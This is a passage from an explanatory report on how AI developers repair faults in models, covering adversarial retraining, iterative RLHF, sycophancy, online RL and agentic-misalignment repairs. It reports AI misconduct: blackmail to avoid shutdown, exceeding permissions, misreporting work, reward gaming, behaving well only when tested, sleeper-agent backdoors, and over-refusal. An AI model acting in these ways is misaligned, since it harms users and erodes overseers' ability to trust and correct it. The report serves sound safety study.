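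A developer who made one small repair a week would spend about \$940 a year renting chips for the final runs. Buying 10,000 human comparisons for each repair would add \$2.6 million to \$10.4 million. If a model made the comparisons instead, they would add less than \$5,200 at Lambert's price.

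## What have repeated rounds of repair achieved in practice?

Repairs add up only if each round fixes something new without undoing earlier fixes. Researchers measured this in 2019 with a small classifier over three rounds of retraining. The evidence on deployed assistants is weaker because it comes mostly from their developers, who choose which cases to describe and usually compare an updated model with an older one that differs in many ways. To isolate the effect of a repair, a developer would have to train a second model with the same update but without the repair data. OpenAI does not report doing this in any of its cases below.

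### A classifier under repeated attack

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) first fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to classify messages as offensive or safe. Paid workers then tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would label as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries at each point, and saw the classifier's label after every try, which helped them find its weaknesses.

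After collecting 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers trained a new classifier on most of them, together with the Wikipedia comments and nine harmless messages per attack. Workers then attacked the new classifier, and the process continued for three rounds, with each classifier trained on the attacks from all the rounds so far.

The researchers scored the classifiers with $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall $R$ (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags):

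$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Classifier | Attackers' average score against it (out of 5) | $F_1$ on attacks from all rounds | $F_1$ on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 0 | 83.3 |
| After round 1 | 2.56 | 40.6 | 81.3 |
| After round 2 | 1.6 | 55.5 | 78.9 |
| After round 3 | – | 67.6 | 78.0 |

The attackers' scores are the clearest sign of progress, because every round brought new attacks. The first retraining cut the average score by 44%, and the second cut the remaining score by 38%.

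The $F_1$ scores on attacks exaggerate the progress. The original classifier scores 0 because the researchers collected only messages that had fooled it, and each later classifier scores 0 on the attacks that workers aimed at it for the same reason. The rise from 55.5 to 67.6 in the last round comes entirely from the newest attacks. On the older ones, the final classifier scored slightly lower than the one before, with 78.2 versus 79.0 on the first round's attacks and 62.1 versus 64.4 on the second's. The classifier from round 1 caught some of the third round's attacks, although all of them had fooled the classifier from round 2.

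Dinan and colleagues also trained comparison classifiers on the same number of ordinary offensive messages, which workers wrote without trying to fool a classifier. These classifiers scored 27.4, 41.7 and 41.8 on the attacks, so the last 1,000 ordinary messages improved the score by almost nothing. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with 1 to 3% of the attacks, which relied more on negation, figures of speech and general knowledge. Workers who attacked the current classifier kept finding messages it got wrong. The comparison classifiers did better on ordinary offensive messages, where the last of them scored 88.0 and the last attack-trained classifier scored 83.7.

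The repairs also made the classifier flag more harmless comments, an error comparable to over-refusal in an assistant. On the Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 82% to 86%, but precision fell from 85% to 71%. The share of flagged comments that were harmless therefore roughly doubled, from 15% to 29%.

The researchers then changed the task, showing workers part of a friendly chat and asking them to continue it with an offensive reply. In one example, a speaker mentions a love of reading and the other answers "reading the menu doesnt count". Attackers averaged 2.89 points against the final classifier, more than they had scored against its predecessor on single messages. The classifier read only the last message, so more examples of single messages could not have taught it to recognise an insult that depends on the conversation. Fixing this weakness properly required giving the classifier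 the earlier conversation as well as new training data. After training on the new attacks, a version that read the whole conversation scored 66.4, and a version that read only the reply scored 59.0.

### Weekly retraining at Anthropic and Meta

Assistants are harder to retrain in this way because most questions have many acceptable answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at Anthropic with a model of 52 billion parameters. For about five weeks, the company retrained the assistant roughly once a week. Paid workers chatted with the current versions and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The researchers added these choices to the older data, trained a new reward model on all of it, and used that model to train a new assistant with RL. The weekly rounds added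 22,000 comparisons to the 96,000 earlier ones about helpfulness.

Fresh comparisons matter because a reward model is least reliable on replies unlike those it was trained on. The first reward model is trained on an early assistant's replies, few of which are as good as the high-scoring replies that RL then pushes the assistant towards. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the same explanation, and describes repeated rounds as effective but expensive and slow. When people compare replies from the current assistant, the next reward model gets examples of the kind it will have to score.

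The same reasoning applies to repair with SFT. After one round of training on the February fault, the assistant might keep its answer when a user simply insists on 28 days, but still give in when the user claims to have checked a calendar. Conversations with the old assistant would mostly contain the failure that the developer has already fixed.

Judging replies also becomes harder as they improve. Anthropic's final reward model matched the workers' choices in 74% of comparisons from the earliest data and 67% of those from the weekly rounds. RL also makes an assistant's replies less varied, which would make the new data less varied too. Anthropic partly dealt with this by giving workers several versions of the assistant at once.

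Workers clearly preferred the final assistant to one trained only on the earlier data. But the final assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained two assistants with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One learned only from the earliest data. The other learned from an even mixture of the earliest data, the weekly data, and comparisons from an intermediate method in which a reward model picked the best of several replies. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

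This controlled comparison is good evidence that data from better models make a better assistant. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, which supplied only a third of the mixture. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the quality of the workers improved during the project, which would have made the later data better regardless of the models. Because they compared finished assistants, the results do not show whether the fifth week helped as much as the first.

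All the weekly comparisons were about general helpfulness. Earlier in the project, Anthropic had also dealt with a more specific fault, which was that many versions of the assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame how they collected data on harmful conversations. They had asked workers to pick the more harmful reply, so the data contained many replies to avoid but few thoughtful answers to delicate requests. Refusing was easy to learn and scored well. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem, but the researchers concluded that workers should have chosen the best reply instead.

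Meta also worked on Llama 2 in roughly weekly rounds, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The company started with 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets and kept them in the training mixture throughout, much as developers do with replay data. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites the work of both companies as evidence that repeated rounds can significantly improve a model. It adds that outside researchers lack full access to the data, models and training details, so they cannot easily check how much of the improvement came from repetition.

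Dinan et al. and Bai et al. trained a new model in each round on the old and new data combined. Their results support retraining on a growing dataset, but are much weaker evidence about a long series of short repairs to one checkpoint, where any damage from one repair carries over to the next.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o also came from new post-training, and the company has published no measure of what most of them achieved. The exception is the April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Before releasing it, OpenAI had run automated tests on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, had experienced staff spend time talking to the model, and tried the new version with a small share of ChatGPT's users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

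OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally gave good results, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against the good results. The company released the update. Willison thinks the biggest mistake of the episode was trusting those results over the testers' judgment.

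The user trial was also a poor check on this change because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update's new reward signal used. If users like being flattered, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in both training and the trial. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

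Each change in the update had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, so a developer that tests each repair separately also has to test the combined release, including for faults that none of the repairs was meant to affect.

OpenAI responded mainly by changing its testing. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and said that problems such as deception, unreliability and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) could now block a launch, even if user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it considered the update too minor.

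### The update for users in distress

OpenAI's update of 3 October 2025 was closer to a planned repair. It targeted three areas in which ChatGPT's answers could do serious harm: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the assistant. For each area, OpenAI published estimates from real traffic, automated test results and clinicians' assessments. The first two compare the new model with the GPT-5 version of 15 August, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o.

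| Subject of conversation | Undesired replies in real traffic | Acceptable replies in automated test | Undesired replies, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 27% before, 92% after | 39% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 77% before, 91% after | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 50% before, 97% after | 42% fewer |

All nine figures improved, so the answers probably did too, but the size of the improvement is harder to judge. OpenAI built the new automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A new model that failed just as often, but on different prompts, would also have scored higher on those tests.

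The estimates from real traffic avoid this problem but have others. OpenAI warns that the conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably, and that its definitions may change. The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. Some of these changes may have affected which conversations the new model received and how they went.

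The model also improved in areas that OpenAI hadn't described as targets. For example, unacceptable answers in a test about sexual exploitation fell from 21.5% to 9.0%. Either the repair had wide effects, or the new version contained other improvements that may have helped in the target areas too. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty with its repair for relationship guidance.

A few results got worse. The share of acceptable answers on extremism fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a test of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. With that many questions, chance could produce a difference of about 2 percentage points, so the rise in hallucination is more likely to be real than the fall in accuracy. OpenAI doesn't say what caused either change.

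With the update, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for later models. It also wrote difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide, a setting in which its models had been less reliable. It estimates that the new models answered reliably in over 95% of these conversations. But in a separate account of what it calls safety summaries, OpenAI describes recognising risks that become clear only over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

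### How the goblins came back

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was nearly harmless and easy to count, yet it lasted through several models. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was too familiar with them. During the investigation, a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked staff to check for creature words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the first link to the cause only after the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

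The mentions of goblins were linked to the optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentions. By these figures, responses with the personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as responses without it. OpenAI then compared answers to the same problems from RL training. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers that didn't.

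Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as the model mentioned creatures more often with the prompt, its mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. Developers also reuse answers from RL as examples for SFT, so a habit can pass from one training stage to another and then to the next model. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5.

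Unlike a short repair, a full rerun of post-training from a clean checkpoint avoids damage stored in the old weights, but it will not remove a fault that is also in the data. Cleaning the data takes some care, because several other creatures turned out to be part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 made GPT-5.4 mention creatures less often. GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, never offered the personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained after it repaired the reward and data, so its account is better evidence that it had found the cause than that the repair worked.

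A word search can find mentions of goblins but not sycophancy, so sycophancy that spread from one part of training to another in a similar way could go unnoticed for longer.

### The version that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex the following month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

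OpenAI had recently claimed progress on this fault. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* describes an internal test based on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. A few weeks later, Astra's successor was exceeding its permissions again, though the two sets of tests may have differed, so the extent of the regression is unclear.

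The cause may have been an attempt to fix something else. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI faced a trade-off between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its permissions. Persistence makes an assistant less frustrating to use, but an assistant that never stops may look for a way round an obstacle that someone put there on purpose.

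The testing worked better than it had for GPT-4o. In 2025, OpenAI had no test for the fault and released the update despite its testers' doubts. In 2026, it had tests for overstepping and misreporting, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from users because of poor results. The tests caught the regression, but the published accounts do not describe an attempt to repair the model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after news of the shelved model (*OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol*, 2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company also extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests because of the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. These safeguards operate outside the model's weights. It is unclear from the launch reports whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 or trained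 the new version separately, and how GPT-6.2 performs on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, so the release alone is not evidence of a successful repair.

### Retraining from live use

Cursor, the maker of the programming tool, updates its models much more often than OpenAI updates ChatGPT, and uses its customers' reactions as the reward. It first did this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

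$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Without a separate filter, it learns when to make no suggestion.

Tab also shows in mathematical terms why the data have to be fresh. The training method changes the weights in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

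Here $J$ is the average reward, $x$ is the state of the user's code, $y$ is what the model does, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Updating the weights along this gradient makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The formula is correct only if the average is taken over the current model's actions, as the subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ indicates. Once the weights change, the old suggestions come from a different model, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to collect valid data for the next step. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and gathering the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

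The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted suggestions at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), but users had fewer unwanted ones to reject, which matters for a tool that interrupts people as they type.

A higher acceptance rate can come from better suggestions or just from fewer bad ones. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub claims that a retrained model in Copilot, its own coding assistant, had a 12% higher acceptance rate and that users accepted and kept 20% more suggested characters. The second figure is better evidence that the suggestions improved. GitHub has also released several major updates to a separate Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit.

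Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint for regressions and releases it if the results are good. At that rate, Cursor could release more versions in two days than the number of major updates GPT-4o received in its first year.

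Of the product cases, Cursor's is the closest to an unbroken series of short updates to one model. Each cycle still uses far more data than the 30 million tokens of the hypothetical February repair, but the tokens come from normal use, so Cursor doesn't have to generate them specially. The training also has a broader purpose than fixing one fault, since it rewards whatever users respond well to.

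Cursor gave some users the older version of Composer and others the newer one at the same time. The newer version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and it responded 10.3% faster. This trial had a comparison group, which OpenAI's before-and-after figures lack. But Jackson and colleagues do not say how many users took part, give margins of error, or break the gains down by cycle.

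Retraining so often also introduced new faults. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits it made, but staff noticed the trend and changed the reward.

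Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes such tricks easier to catch, because people with work to do will notice when the model is not helping. Each trick then reveals a defect in the training. They add the condition that the reward must truly capture what users want. Whether code stays in a project is a fairly demanding test of whether users wanted it. A thumbs-up was too weak a test for GPT-4o, because people sometimes like answers that are bad for them.

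The February fault is a difficult case for this method because a user who is sure that the month had 28 days may well give a thumbs-down to an assistant that politely repeats the correct answer. If the developer used that rating as a reward, each round would make the assistant a little more likely to give in.

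## Does a repair hold outside the cases it was trained on?

A developer repairs an assistant by fine-tuning it on a few thousand conversations, then releases it to people who will say things that those conversations didn't contain. The repair may improve only the cases the developer tested, it may also improve similar cases, or it may change the tendency that caused the fault. The table shows these three possibilities for the February fault.

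| Result | In the February example | Test that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The tested cases improve | The assistant keeps a correct date when a user insists on a wrong one | New cases written in the same way as the training data |
| Similar cases improve | It also keeps correct answers about chemistry or grammar, against other kinds of objection | Cases from another source, with different subjects and wording |
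| The underlying tendency changes | It also stops praising bad business plans, and as a coding agent it reports failed tests to a user who hopes for good news | Open-ended audits and practical tasks that played no part in building or choosing the repair |

A developer who improves only the tested cases hasn't fixed the underlying problem. A good score on an easier test is weak evidence that a repair will hold on harder ones. A3's repair, for example, did well on the system's own queries, but much of the sycophancy remained on an outside test.

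### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic compared several repairs for a much more serious fault. In its tests for "agentic misalignment", a model works as an agent, carrying out a task by itself with tools such as email. In one fictional scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

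*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account, attributes the misbehavior mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about AIs that behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

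The researchers first tried the obvious repair, which was to train the model on good behaviour in situations much like the tests. They used Claude to generate scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The average rate of misconduct across tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

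The researchers then kept the same kind of scenario and changed the answers. They had the model write new ones with an extra instruction in its system prompt, for example to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to answer that way without it. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice, whereas the earlier ones had often just ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the best of these datasets reduced misconduct to about 3%. Dataset size does not explain the difference, because the results were similar when the researchers cut datasets to 8,000 transcripts each.

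| Data used to repair Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to these tests almost removed the fault on the tests, but it did not reduce misconduct in a broader automated audit that the researchers had kept out of training. Such a repair can leave a developer worse informed than before, because the tests no longer detect a fault that the model still has elsewhere.

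Something similar seems to have happened in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only Anthropic products trained on these test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training cases. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

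Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. They object to using it for blackmail because they see blackmail as one sign of a wider failure. The February fault could be a narrow fault or a sign of a wider failure. Huang and Zhang found that backing down when challenged is largely separate from following a user's opinion, so a developer might fix the first directly without changing the second.

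### Why advice worked better

The most efficient repair used conversations in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether to let automatic defences act without human approval in more cases, because attackers are exploiting the wait for approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, says that people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

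The 3 million tokens of advice are less than a third of the data in the hypothetical February repair. On the misconduct tests, training on the advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model trained on advice did best on an older version of the broad audit. Its good test score is also better evidence that the repair holds outside its training cases, because the training data contained no AI agents tempted to misbehave and the improvement had to carry over from a different kind of situation.

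Training on conversations about ethics did little without the last step of preparing the data. In that step, a new copy of Claude read each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, its written principles for Claude, and rewrote the reply to fit them better. Without it, misconduct was 19%, compared with 22% before any repair. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

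Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model should learn why an action is right as well as what to do. This is plausible, but rewriting the replies may also have improved them in other ways. The researchers say they do not fully understand why their methods work. They tested Anthropic's models with Anthropic's own audit, so other developers may get different results.

### Training on documents

The researchers also tried synthetic document training, which trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents in order to change what it expects or believes. Some of the texts were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discussed Claude's constitution. Others were stories about AIs that behave well, including many about ordinary difficult conversations. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test scenarios.

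Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% above because these experiments measured only blackmail and began with a base model that had received little other training. In a related experiment, the rate was still falling when the dataset reached 350 million tokens.

Models learned the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues suggest this is because models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas answering questions about unfamiliar facts in a chat may teach them to make things up. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, so they had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

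With this method, training the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens would take only about 90 chip-hours. But the method does not fit easily into a small repair, because Anthropic trained the base model on the documents before turning it into an assistant. A developer that copied the method would then have to rerun post-training.

### Repairs for ten faults

Anthropic's experiments on blackmail covered one group of related tests. Chen and colleagues looked for repairs to ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and leaking private information, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, so the roughly 150 scored attempts per fault took about 75 GPU-hours.

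The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks (standard tests) at once, without seeing the test questions. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the repair had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The baseline is the model's score before the repair. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is lower when progress is uneven. A repair that closed 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another would have an arithmetic mean of 41% but a geometric mean of only 9%. If the model failed to improve on any one benchmark, the overall score was zero.

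The best repairs closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. These figures are somewhat too high, because the best of about 150 attempts probably benefited from lucky measurements.

Each fault had a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the leading repair did better than the original model on all ten. Some of these held-out tests were more demanding than others. The power-seeking test used different games from the same collection. The test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing, switched to an agent that used tools. The sycophancy test used a new dataset in which the user objects repeatedly, which is close to the February fault.

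The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and talks to the model. The repairs reduced almost every fault in conversations of one, three and five turns. The same methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

These results depended on using several benchmarks. When agents working on prompt injection optimised for only one, their best repair closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on a second, but made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9%. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised for one benchmark. Every team made progress on its own benchmark, but the average change on the other tests was close to zero.

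Even within sycophancy, repairs worked better on some tests than on others. Using only SFT, the best repairs closed about 40% of the gap on a test of honest feedback but only about 1% on ELEPHANT, a test of flattery in personal matters. Repairs with a wider choice of training methods closed 68% and 33%, respectively. The most useful addition was an objective that trains the model under pressure to match the word probabilities it gives without pressure. The comparison used one small model and one run per condition, and did not include the held-out test.

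A higher benchmark score did not always mean a better audit result. In one experiment, agents limited to unusual methods found a sycophancy repair that beat the original search on the benchmarks but did hardly better than no repair in the Petri audit.

A repair can also do well across many tests for the wrong reason. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring repair scored 48, compared with 22 for the best one the researchers accepted. They rejected the higher-scoring repair because it made the model more reluctant to answer harmless requests. A model that refuses more requests of all kinds will score better on tests that contain only harmful ones.

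Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format, also fell after the accepted repair for each of the ten faults. For five faults, including deception and jailbreaks, they fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. Each fall was small enough to pass the researchers' check, but ten falls in ten cases are unlikely to be chance.

### A small repair of an early Opus 4.8

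Chen and colleagues also applied the approach to an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model. The checkpoint had already received some supervised training with safety data, but not most of Anthropic's usual safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 datasets. The best one had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data. Training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had all of its safety training.

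This is strong evidence that a small repair can reduce many measured faults at once, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace full safety training. Sonnet 5 used the Petri audit to choose between datasets, so the 65% comes from the test whose score it was trying to improve. The paper version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), adds that the result covers only these ten faults and does not directly apply to overall alignment.

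### From conversation to action

Anthropic's advice data consisted only of conversations, but training on it also improved a model's behaviour as an agent. Ordinary chat training has carried over less well. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a model that became misaligned after learning to cheat in training. Standard RLHF made the model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, according to the summary in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026).

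A model can refuse a request in words and still carry it out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, as agents in areas such as finance and medicine. One model wrote "I understand your request but I must follow data protection protocols" but requested the protected data anyway. All six did this at least occasionally, and there were 219 cases even when the system prompt included an instruction to check that each action was authorised.

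Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look. Cartagena and Teixeira judged the text a model wrote after it finished using its tools, so a model could have looked up the records and then withheld them. It would still have accessed data it should have left alone, and a test of the reply alone would have passed it.

Safe behaviour may also be harder to carry over to new tasks than ability. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents included a simulated drone and a language model that worked with customer records. They imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher much less accurately than the other.

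The researchers explain this with the Lipschitz constant, a measure of how sharply an output can change when the input changes. If $f$ gives the best way to carry out each task $V$, the constant is the largest possible value of this ratio:

$$\frac{\lVert f(V_1)-f(V_2)\rVert}{\lVert V_1-V_2\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction measures how much the best behaviours for two tasks differ, and the bottom measures how much the tasks themselves differ. If a drone's destination moves by one metre, the shortest route hardly changes, but the safest route may switch to the other side of a restricted area, which would make the old route a poor guide to the new one.

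Slutzky and colleagues prove that safety requirements can raise this constant in a simple class of control systems. The proof doesn't cover language models, so the evidence for those is their experiment with a Llama model. If the explanation holds more widely, training on more examples of the same few tasks will do little to improve safety on new tasks.

### Whether later training undoes the repair

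Kutasov and colleagues used small Claude models, some of which had received document training, to test whether the gains survive later training. After RL that rewarded harmless behaviour, the models that started out better were still ahead. But this RL had the same goal as the repair. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survived extensive RL on other tasks.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping business whose dispatchers follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Training that favours different behaviour can be much more damaging.

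The researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with decisions that favoured profit over the charter and repeated the fine-tuning. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In chat tests, it still stated the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before, so only a test of its decisions revealed the change.

Documents were also a weak substitute for examples. When the fine-tuning data demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the documents. In a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank further when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone applying them.

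The type of later training also mattered. In another model, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points after SFT but by only 8 after RL without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues used an artificial task and may not have reproduced what large developers do. Their results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's later training supported the behaviour described in the documents. A developer of an assistant can't assume that its later training will do the same, since data from earlier rounds may come partly from users who rewarded flattery.

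There is some evidence that safety training persists in agents. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut in which it survived later training for helpfulness. Unwanted behaviour can also persist. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when given a particular trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive SFT, RLHF and training against attacks, which sometimes made the models better at hiding it. An ordinary fault such as sycophancy has no planted trigger, so it may be easier to remove.

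### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. This can make a repair look better than it is, even if the test is very different from the training data. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, trained models not to act covertly against their users' wishes. Misconduct fell, but because the models were aware of being tested, it was unclear how much of the improvement would hold outside tests.

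Developers can reduce, but not eliminate, the risk that a model passes a test because it recognizes it. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario, so these models could not have read about it. Later Claude models might have, which makes their perfect scores on that test less informative. Chen and colleagues, in their work on larger models, rejected repairs that made a model show more awareness of being tested. This check detects only awareness that is visible in the conversation.

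### Data and tests that favour a lasting repair

For the February fault, the example replies should give reasons, such as the leap year and the lack of evidence from the user. The examples should vary in form as well as subject. In one of Anthropic's RL experiments, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat requests. The tools were no use for those requests, but the model's behaviour as an agent improved faster.

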